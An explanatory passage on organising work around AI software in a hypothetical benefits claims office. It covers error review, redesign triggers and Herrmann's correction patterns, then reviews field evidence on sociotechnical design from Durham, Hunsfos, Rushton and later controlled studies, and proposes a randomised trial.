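Suppose a new version makes only 250 errors, 110 among the reviewed claims and 140 among the others. If reviewers remove the same share of errors as before (about 64 per cent), 40 remain in the reviewed group, and the office sends out 180 wrong decisions. The software makes fewer errors, but its confidence scores now predict less accurately where they are. The office would have to choose again which claims people review.

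Other changes reopen different parts of the design:

| Change | Variance analysis | Division of tasks | Authority and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version | If tests on old claims reveal new kinds of error | If accuracy or confidence scores change for any type of claim | If the software can now do something it could not do before, such as send letters |
| New data, such as photographs of handwritten rent letters | Always, because there are new ways to misread a figure | If the software reads the new documents less accurately | If the vendor's contract does not cover them |
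| A new group of users | Always, because they will make different mistakes | If they lack the time or skill to check the output | Always |

New users can change a system even when the software stays the same. Suppose telephone staff start using the software to tell callers whether they are likely to qualify. A caseworker treats its output as a proposal to check against the documents, but a caller who hears "probably not" may never apply. The office has then in effect refused a claim with no file, no reviewer and no right of appeal. Somebody has to take responsibility for those answers before the telephone staff get access.

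### Herrmann's patterns for correcting AI

Many organisations that use AI rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the output. Herrmann argues that this person also needs an organisation in the loop. Management has to make clear who may adapt the output and give them time to do it. Supervisors have to back people who challenge the AI, and anyone affected by a correction has to be able to understand it. For example, if a caseworker overrules the software, the appeals team should be able to see why.

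Herrmann describes ten patterns for organising this. He rates effort separately, from 1 (little or none) to 4 (very high), on eight dimensions such as quality management and continuous improvement. For continuous improvement, level 1 means waiting for the supplier's next version, and level 4 means the whole company works on improving the AI. The levels below are approximate because they come from his remarks on how the patterns fit these dimensions.

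| Pattern | What it might mean in the claims office | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI as part of a controlled workflow | The software moves claims along and people check them at set points | 2–3 |
| Top-down regulation | Only a few named users may adjust the software | Not rated |
| Bottom-up improvement | Caseworkers make provisional changes and a team decides which to keep | 3 |
| Appropriation | Staff turn what they learn from the AI into simple rules | 3 |
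| Explanation as an organisational task | An analyst helps caseworkers to work out the reasons for a proposal | 2–4 |
| Organisational learning | Errors that recur lead to a better application form | 3–4 |
| Discussion as part of the work | Teams meet to talk through doubtful proposals | 2–4 |
| AI as a teammate | Teams consult the software during meetings and negotiate which tasks to give it | 2–4 |
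| AI as a powerful tool | A trained caseworker uses it alone for a single task | 1–2 |
| AI as a sparring partner | Caseworkers decide first, then compare their answer with the software's | 2 |

Herrmann expects effort to rise when the technology is unreliable, the cases are unusual, or the work passes between several people. He also expects that more effort will bring more of the benefits of human-centred AI, but says he has not backed the patterns or the levels with empirical evidence. The patterns are most useful as options to choose from. The claims office could treat the software as a tool for drafting letters, where a caseworker sees every mistake, and save the more demanding bottom-up pattern for reading payslips, where one fault affects many claims. It already uses the sparring partner pattern in its monthly practice claims.

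### Constant change and stated triggers

A serious objection to incompletion is that endless redesign exhausts people. In *Collected Papers of Roger Harrison*, Harrison observed in the 1990s that many organisations were by then in "a constant state of startup". Trist compared organisational change to bereavement, because people have to give up skills and identities they took years to acquire. A caseworker who has learned three versions of a system in two years may not bother to learn the fourth properly.

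Constant change also makes it harder to hold people accountable. If a tenant appeals in June against a March decision, and the rules, software and reviewers have all changed since, it may be impossible to say who should have caught the mistake.

The office can answer much of this by stating in advance what will trigger a review and otherwise leaving the design alone. It should also record with each decision which software version and rules were in force. A trigger should rarely be set off by chance but still detect a real rise in errors. The monthly random sample of 400 unreviewed claims should contain about 4 errors at present. With a trigger of 6 errors, chance alone would cause a review roughly every five months. A trigger of 9 would cause a needless review only about once in four years, and would still give the office an 85 per cent chance of noticing within a month if the error rate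 tripled.

Triggers miss smaller changes, though. With the new version described above, 1.75 per cent of unreviewed decisions would be wrong, but the sample would reach 9 errors in only about one month in four, so the office should test each version before installing it. Triggers also miss whatever nobody measures, such as the slow loss of experienced staff, so the office needs a few reviews at fixed dates.

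| When | What the office reviews | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly during the changeover | Backlog, and problems in the district that is changing | Design team and district staff |
| Monthly | Sampled errors, appeals and reasons for corrections, with a full review if the sample contains 9 errors or more | Analyst and claims teams |
| Before each new software version | Its results on old claims, including what reviewers catch | Analyst and a group of caseworkers |
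| Before any new type of document, group of users or benefit rule | The parts of the design that the change affects | Design group, with the vendor if necessary |
| Every six months | Pay, promotion, training and workload, and caseworkers' scores on closed claims | Managers and staff representatives |
| Yearly | The whole design, including temporary rules that nobody needs any more | Head of the office, staff representatives and the tenants' advice service |

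## Judging the result: what field studies have found

At its first yearly review, the claims office will have to decide whether the new way of working is better than the old one. Researchers have asked this about sociotechnical designs since the 1950s, and their answers have depended heavily on what they measured and what they compared the designs with.

### What to measure

A design can improve one result and damage another, so an evaluation needs several measures.

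| Outcome | What the office could measure | How a simpler figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Claims settled per hour of staff time, including appeals | Counting decisions rewards hasty ones that staff later have to redo |
| Errors | Rechecks of a random sample of decisions | Successful appeals leave out everyone who never appealed |
| Safety | Tenants who lose their homes while waiting | The average wait can fall while urgent claims wait longer |
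| Job quality | Questions about Emery's six requirements, sickness absence and resignations | If unhappy people leave, a survey of those who remain looks better |
| Recovery from disturbance | Days needed to clear the backlog after the software fails | In a quiet year, a fragile system looks as good as a robust one |

Safety needs to be measured separately, even when everything else improves. Lardner, an occupational psychologist, writes that self-managing teams have an established record of raising productivity and job satisfaction. But critics have questioned whether these teams suit safety-critical work, and there are anecdotes of safety lapses.

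When a measure of success also determines pay, evaluators need a second measure to check it. At Hunsfos, the main index of success was the quality bonus, so the operators had a reason to improve exactly what the researchers were counting. Engelstad therefore checked whether the mill was using extra materials to achieve quality, and found that it wasn't. During the experiment the department used 16 per cent less chlorine and 14 per cent less magnesium oxide per ton of pulp. These figures are good evidence that quality did not depend on using more of these chemicals, but they don't show that the new organisation saved chemicals, because both had been falling before the experiment.

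### Comparisons and timing

Suppose errors in the districts with the new design fall from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent of decisions. If errors also fall from 1.6 to 1.4 per cent in the districts that kept the old one, perhaps because the vendor has improved the software, the new design accounts for only about half the improvement.

Comparing a department only with its own past is especially risky because organisations tend to redesign departments that are in trouble, and an unusually bad year is often followed by an ordinary one even if nothing changes in how the work is organised. At Hunsfos, the researchers chose the pulp department partly because it had room for significant improvement and capable, willing local leaders. These were sensible reasons, but they make the department's results a poor guide to what would happen in an average one.

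The length of a study also affects its findings. In early 1966, when the timber was bad, the bonus for fir pulp strength was 63 per cent of the maximum. It rose to 90 per cent later that year and dropped to 71 per cent in 1967. A researcher who left at the end of 1966 would have reported a gain of 27 percentage points, while one who stayed another year would have reported a gain of 8.

### Durham and Ahmedabad

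The most famous result comes from the Durham coal mines. Trist reports that output under composite working was 25 per cent higher than on a comparable conventional face, at lower cost. Accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as common, and only one man left the composite faces in two years.

The comparison was good for its time, because both faces had the same equipment and similar conditions. But even if the organisation of work made no difference, the composite face would have had the higher output half the time. A gap of 25 per cent looks too big to be luck, but we can't be sure without knowing how much output varied between faces organised in the same way. The researchers who measured the output also already thought this kind of organisation promising.

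The second early test took place at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, which employed 9,000 people. A. K. Rice of the Tavistock visited in 1953 and, through an interpreter, mentioned the idea of making a group of workers responsible for a group of looms. The workers returned the next day with their own scheme and asked to try it. Trist writes that the results in the automatic weaving shed surpassed expectations, though he gives no output figures. The firm later extended the method to its non-automatic sheds.

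*Semi-Autonomous Work Teams* (Charles, 2000) reports that Rice compared the groups with the existing production lines, but workers on those lines began to form groups of their own. This suggests that people liked the idea. It also spoiled the comparison, because the researchers could no longer see what would have happened without the groups.

Eric Miller's follow-up, published in 1975, found that the non-automatic sheds had gradually gone back to conventional working. Training had lapsed, new middle managers knew little about the original change, and senior managers had turned to marketing and diversification. The automatic sheds had kept the group method and their high performance. All the sheds belonged to one firm, so its owners' general attitude to sharing power cannot explain the difference. Perhaps group working suited the automatic looms better, but nobody tested this.

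No other mill in the city copied the method. Trist asked the leader of the textile workers' union why, and the leader said the other owners did not want to share power. That is plausible, but his position may have inclined him to think so.

### Norway and the failure to spread

The Norwegian researchers planned for their results to spread. Besides Hunsfos, they ran experiments in a wire-drawing department, a fertiliser plant and a factory that assembled electrical panels. They expected these four prominent sites to persuade the rest of Norwegian industry to follow. Three of the four kept their new organisation, but few other firms did follow, and Trist concedes the prediction was wrong.

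The operators at Hunsfos had become more interested in their work. Before the experiment, the department had made about one suggestion a year through the company's scheme, but at meetings in March and August 1966 the operators made 53. Some of them were disappointed, though, when managers lost interest the following year. Engelstad doubted that a change in one department could last unless the rest of the company adjusted to it.

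Mumford describes resistance in Norway from workers, who generally believed that any change started by management would make things worse, and from engineers, who saw a threat to their status. Sweden took up the idea much more widely, with between 500 and 1,000 projects of various kinds by 1973. Swedish employers had a practical reason to try it, because young, educated workers were refusing the dullest jobs. Across Europe, Mumford adds, few of the 1970s projects had any long-term success.

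Pasmore, Winby and colleagues (2018), who support sociotechnical design, argue in *Reflections* that it spread slowly, despite what they call compelling evidence that it worked, because leaders feared giving workers more control. Some managers certainly had this fear, but a manager could also have read the evidence and reasonably found it less than compelling, particularly after the American results.

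### The Rushton mine

Rushton, in Pennsylvania, was the American mine where a second self-regulating section split the union. Its evidence is unusually useful because the Ford Foundation paid for an evaluation independent of the researchers who designed the change. Paul Goodman, an organisational researcher at Carnegie-Mellon University, carried it out.

*Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (Goodman, 1980) describes the plan, which the presidents of the mine and the miners' union agreed to sponsor in 1973. In one section, two men who laid track and brought supplies joined the usual crew of six. The crews directed their own daily work and learned one another's jobs, and every member earned the top rate. The foreman became responsible for safety instead of production.

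Trist, who helped to run the project, described its productivity and safety results as comparable to the earlier British ones. Goodman found "slight" improvements in productivity over three years, along with better attitudes, safety practices and skills. Both accounts report that productivity improved, but they seem to differ on how much, since few people would call the 25 per cent gain in Durham slight.

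Measuring productivity in a mine is difficult because a crew under a bad roof will produce less coal however well it is organised. Epple, Fidler and Goodman (1977), in *Estimating Economic Consequences in Organizational Effectiveness Experiments*, set out to separate the effect of the experiment from such conditions. They had weekly figures for the experimental section and two others, covering 46 weeks before the change and 46 weeks after it. For each section, they estimated an equation of this general form:

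tons produced = *a* + *b*₁ × working time + *b*₂ × crew size + *b*₃ × roof conditions + …

They proposed three tests of whether the experiment had made a difference. The simplest is to check whether the constant, *a*, is higher in the experimental section. This would miss a crew that did better only under a bad roof, so the second test is to check whether any of the numbers in the equation differ. But some might be higher and others lower, leaving the overall effect unclear.

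The third test avoids this problem. The researchers put the experimental section's hours, crew size and conditions into the equation for the comparison sections to predict what those sections would have produced in the same circumstances. If the prediction is 1,000 tons a week and the experimental crew produced 1,030, the estimated gain is 3 per cent.

This is much fairer than comparing raw tonnage, but it has a drawback for judging a self-regulating group. Epple and colleagues subtracted delays when they calculated working time. A crew that learned to prevent stoppages would therefore have more working time, and the equation would attribute the extra coal to that time and none to the crew. Operators who fixed their own machines in the studies of 1990 and 1992 improved output in this way. Adjusting for roof conditions makes sense because the crew cannot change the rock, but an evaluator who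 adjusts for something the design is supposed to improve will underestimate the design's effect.

Goodman also looked at other American projects of this type. In the first few years, most improved job satisfaction and reduced absenteeism. Productivity rose in about half and stayed the same in the other half. When he followed up projects that had begun at least five years earlier, at least 75 per cent had stopped, including all of those in unionised workplaces. As with the 90 work teams, we cannot tell how much worse this is than for other management programmes of the period. But a firm that expects ten years of benefits from a design should not assume that the design will last that long.

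### Controlled studies of group working

In 1986 Toby Wall, Nigel Kemp, Paul Jackson and Chris Clegg published one of the most careful tests of autonomous groups, carried out in a British confectionery factory. They compared the groups with conventionally managed workers for long enough to see which effects lasted. Satisfaction with the work itself rose and stayed higher, but they found little effect on motivation or individual performance.

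Charles's review also reports that commitment and mental health did not differ, and that more people left the autonomous groups. The factory became more productive, but Wall and colleagues pointed out that a firm can raise productivity by employing fewer staff, for instance by removing supervisors, without anyone working more efficiently.

This result fits poorly with the usual theory, in which autonomy makes people more motivated and motivated people produce more. The groups had more autonomy and liked their jobs better, but they showed no gain in motivation or output. The result fits better with the argument about variances, which predicts little gain where the work seldom goes wrong.

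An earlier project by Wall and Clegg, also in a sweets factory, had more encouraging results. Healthy Work Campaign's *Job Redesign at a Sweets Manufacturing Company in England* (2019), which draws on both studies, describes a department of 35 people where morale was so low that it was considered the worst place in the factory to work. Groups of workers took over the pace of production, the allocation of jobs and the timing of breaks. Six months later, satisfaction, motivation, performance and mental health had improved, and the gains were still there after eighteen months. The low morale left a lot of room for improvement, which may be why the results were better than in the 1986 study.

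In the same account, an evening shift kept its supervisors for the first year, then switched to group working at its own request. The workers reported more autonomy afterwards but no significant change in mental health. This result is a useful check because people who had asked for the change would be expected to praise it.

Other controlled studies have had similarly mixed results. In 1991, John Cordery and colleagues compared autonomous groups at a new mineral processing plant with conventionally managed sites. The autonomous groups were more satisfied and committed at first, but this advantage shrank. Their absenteeism and turnover were higher than at the other sites, the opposite of the result in Durham. Charles surveyed nine new factory teams three times over nineteen months. The teams brought benefits, but these later seemed to decline, possibly in part because managers had reorganised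 the teams' membership.

### What the reviews add

A single study can mislead, so researchers have also tried to combine results from many. In 1982 William Pasmore and colleagues reviewed 134 sociotechnical experiments, most of which reported success on the outcomes they measured. The share of reported successes can be high even when a method does nothing. Suppose 100 firms try a useless method, and output happens to rise in 50 of them for other reasons. If all 50 publish their results, but only 10 of the other firms do, 83 per cent of the published studies will report success.

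Pasmore knew the evidence had weaknesses, and Charles cites his review among several that found surprisingly few well-designed studies. Epple and colleagues had written more bluntly five years earlier that there was no substantial evidence for the many claims that consultants and managers made about productivity, because most studies did not give the source of their data or rule out other causes. They also noted that people involved in a project tend to overestimate its results.

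In a 1989 review, Rafik Beekun statistically combined 17 studies and found that sociotechnical changes raised productivity on average. Guzzo, Jette and Katzell (1985), in *The Effects of Psychologically Based Intervention Programs on Worker Productivity*, pooled studies of 11 types of programme and found an average gain of nearly half a standard deviation. In a factory where workers averaged 100 units a day with a standard deviation of 10, that gain would raise the average to almost 105. The gain varied with the type of programme, so this average is not an estimate for sociotechnical design in particular.

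Averaging does not remove a bias that most of the studies share. If most sites were willing, pay usually changed along with the organisation, and the researchers were usually also the consultants, combining 17 studies gives a more precise estimate of what happens under those favourable conditions. Later reviewers who looked at autonomous groups in the 1990s concluded that the groups usually raised job satisfaction but had modest and variable effects on performance. That seems a fair summary of the controlled studies as well.

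Self-managed teams eventually spread, at least in name. Charles cites surveys in which 27 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, used them in 1987 and 68 per cent in 1993. In another survey, more than half of organisations were only moderately satisfied with the results of teamworking.

### Kelly's critique

In 1978 the British industrial relations scholar John Kelly published a reappraisal of the sociotechnical approach. He argued that pay incentives explained part of the gains, and that the groups' autonomy was limited and served economic aims. He also argued that "organisational choice" always led to the self-regulating group.

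The argument about pay is difficult to dismiss. Pay changed in almost all of the famous cases: the shared pay packet in Durham, a new progressive payment scheme in Ahmedabad, the quality bonus at Hunsfos and the top rate for everyone at Rushton. When managers at Hunsfos began to worry about the cost of materials in the summer of 1966, the operators did not change how they worked. Engelstad's explanation was that nobody had translated the new goal into terms the operators could use. Kelly could reply that their bonus depended only on quality, so they were not paid to save materials.

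Sheppard's method of continuous mining in the East Midlands is a counter-example, because its groups had consistently high productivity on a flat daily wage. A bonus cannot explain their output, though a good wage may have attracted good miners. Pay therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation. Defenders of sociotechnical design can add that Cherns's principle of support congruence makes pay part of the design. This is a good reason to change pay and organisation together, but anyone who does so cannot credit the results to autonomy alone. Goodman thought that projects relying solely on the appeal of the work itself had not succeeded, which also supports Kelly.

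Kelly was also right about economic aims, but the researchers had never hidden them. Engelstad wrote that neither the Norwegian employers nor the unions would sacrifice rising living standards for better jobs. As Boxer objected, the groups' autonomy was limited too, because others set their goals.

Limited autonomy can still be valuable. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* describes British mining groups with a high level of control over their work. Managers repeatedly tried to weaken that control through new payment systems and technology, but it ended only with full automation and the surveillance that came with it. In Ahmedabad, Communist organisers came to agitate against the experiment and threatened workers' families, but the workers stood by their groups despite the risk, which suggests they valued them.

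The complaint about choice is partly right. Trist describes an alternative at the Standard Motor Company in Coventry in the early 1950s. Car workers there formed 15 "gangs" of 50 to 500 people, which decided who did which job and negotiated their own working rules and bonuses. The company had only 70 foremen for 12,000 workers, and it paid much higher wages than its competitors but had lower unit costs. This form of organisation differed from the small self-regulating group, so there was more than one alternative to close supervision. But the unions had developed it without help from sociotechnical researchers, who did not know about it at the time. When the researchers gave advice, they nearly always recommended the small group.

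The idea of organisational choice still holds despite Kelly's criticism, because it requires only that two forms of organisation can work with the same technology, and Durham had two that did. Kelly did show that designers tend to treat the choice as already made.

### Evidence from automated and AI-based work

Most of this evidence comes from mines, mills and factories of forty or more years ago. A designer organising work around AI needs to know whether the same ideas help there, but the recent research is mostly about other questions.

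There are many controlled experiments on people using AI, but they usually vary the software or its advice and leave the organisation of work alone. Very few of those that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. An office can't learn from these experiments whether its caseworkers should work in groups or who should be able to change the software.

Sociotechnical researchers study the organisation of work, but often without a comparison. Davis and colleagues reflect on four recent projects, involving construction robots, hybrid offices, surgical technology in public hospitals and digital systems for the police. The Quenda-bot project comes closest to a test, but it compared people who had a robot with people who didn't. To learn what the sociotechnical design contributed, the researchers would have needed a second crew using the same robot in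 a job designed only by engineers. Herrmann's work on predictive maintenance lacks a similar comparison.

Few studies seem to have compared two ways of organising work around the same AI system and measured the results. The claim that sociotechnical methods make AI systems work better is therefore mostly an extrapolation from older technology. It may be right, because slow feedback and missing authority cause trouble with any machine. But AI changes some of the conditions, for example by repeating one mistake across thousands of cases.

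### A trial in the claims office

The claims office could run the missing comparison itself. It has ten districts, each with 20 caseworkers and about 1,000 claims a month. All ten would have the same software, pay and staffing. In five districts, a single group would handle each claim from intake to payment, receive the results of its appeals, and make provisional corrections to how the software treats documents. The other five would have separate intake and decision units, and a supervisor would handle problems.

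The office should choose the five districts by drawing lots in public. If managers picked them, they would probably pick the keenest, as the researchers did at Hunsfos. A lottery may also cause less resentment than there was at Rushton, especially if the office promises to extend the new design to the other districts should it work.

Drawing lots also lets researchers calculate how often luck alone would produce the result. There are 252 ways to choose five districts out of ten, so if the design made no difference, the five chosen districts would turn out to be the best five one time in 252, or 0.4 per cent of the time. With one experimental section and two comparison sections, as at Rushton, the experimental section would come first by luck one time in three.

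The office also needs enough data on errors. Suppose that experienced staff recheck 100 random decisions a month in every district for a year, without knowing which design each decision came from. At the current error rate of 1.6 per cent, they would find about 96 errors in the 6,000 decisions from the conventional districts. If the new design prevented a quarter of errors, they would find 72 in the other 6,000. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, so the result would be fairly weak evidence that the new design reduces errors.

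They would learn more by rechecking only the claims that the software marks as uncertain, where 4 per cent of decisions are wrong even after careful review. The same reduction would then give 240 errors against 180, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Differences between districts would make both results less certain. The rechecking would take a lot of staff time, about 250 hours a month at 15 minutes a claim.

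The office could test recovery by switching off the software in all ten districts for a day, without warning but with urgent payments protected, and measuring how long each district takes to clear its backlog. It could address the Hawthorne effect by giving both sets of districts the same amount of training and attention from researchers. The evaluator should not have designed the change or stand to earn money from extending it, and should publish the list of measures before the trial begins.

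This would test the new design as a whole, so even if it worked, the office would not know whether the groups mattered more than the appeal results. Ten districts are too few to test every combination, but the office could later send appeal results to the conventional districts too and see how much the gap narrows.

The evaluator should measure results for six months before the change and at least two years after it, because early gains faded at Hunsfos and in the mineral processing plant. The evaluator should also return after five years, because most of the American projects had stopped by then.
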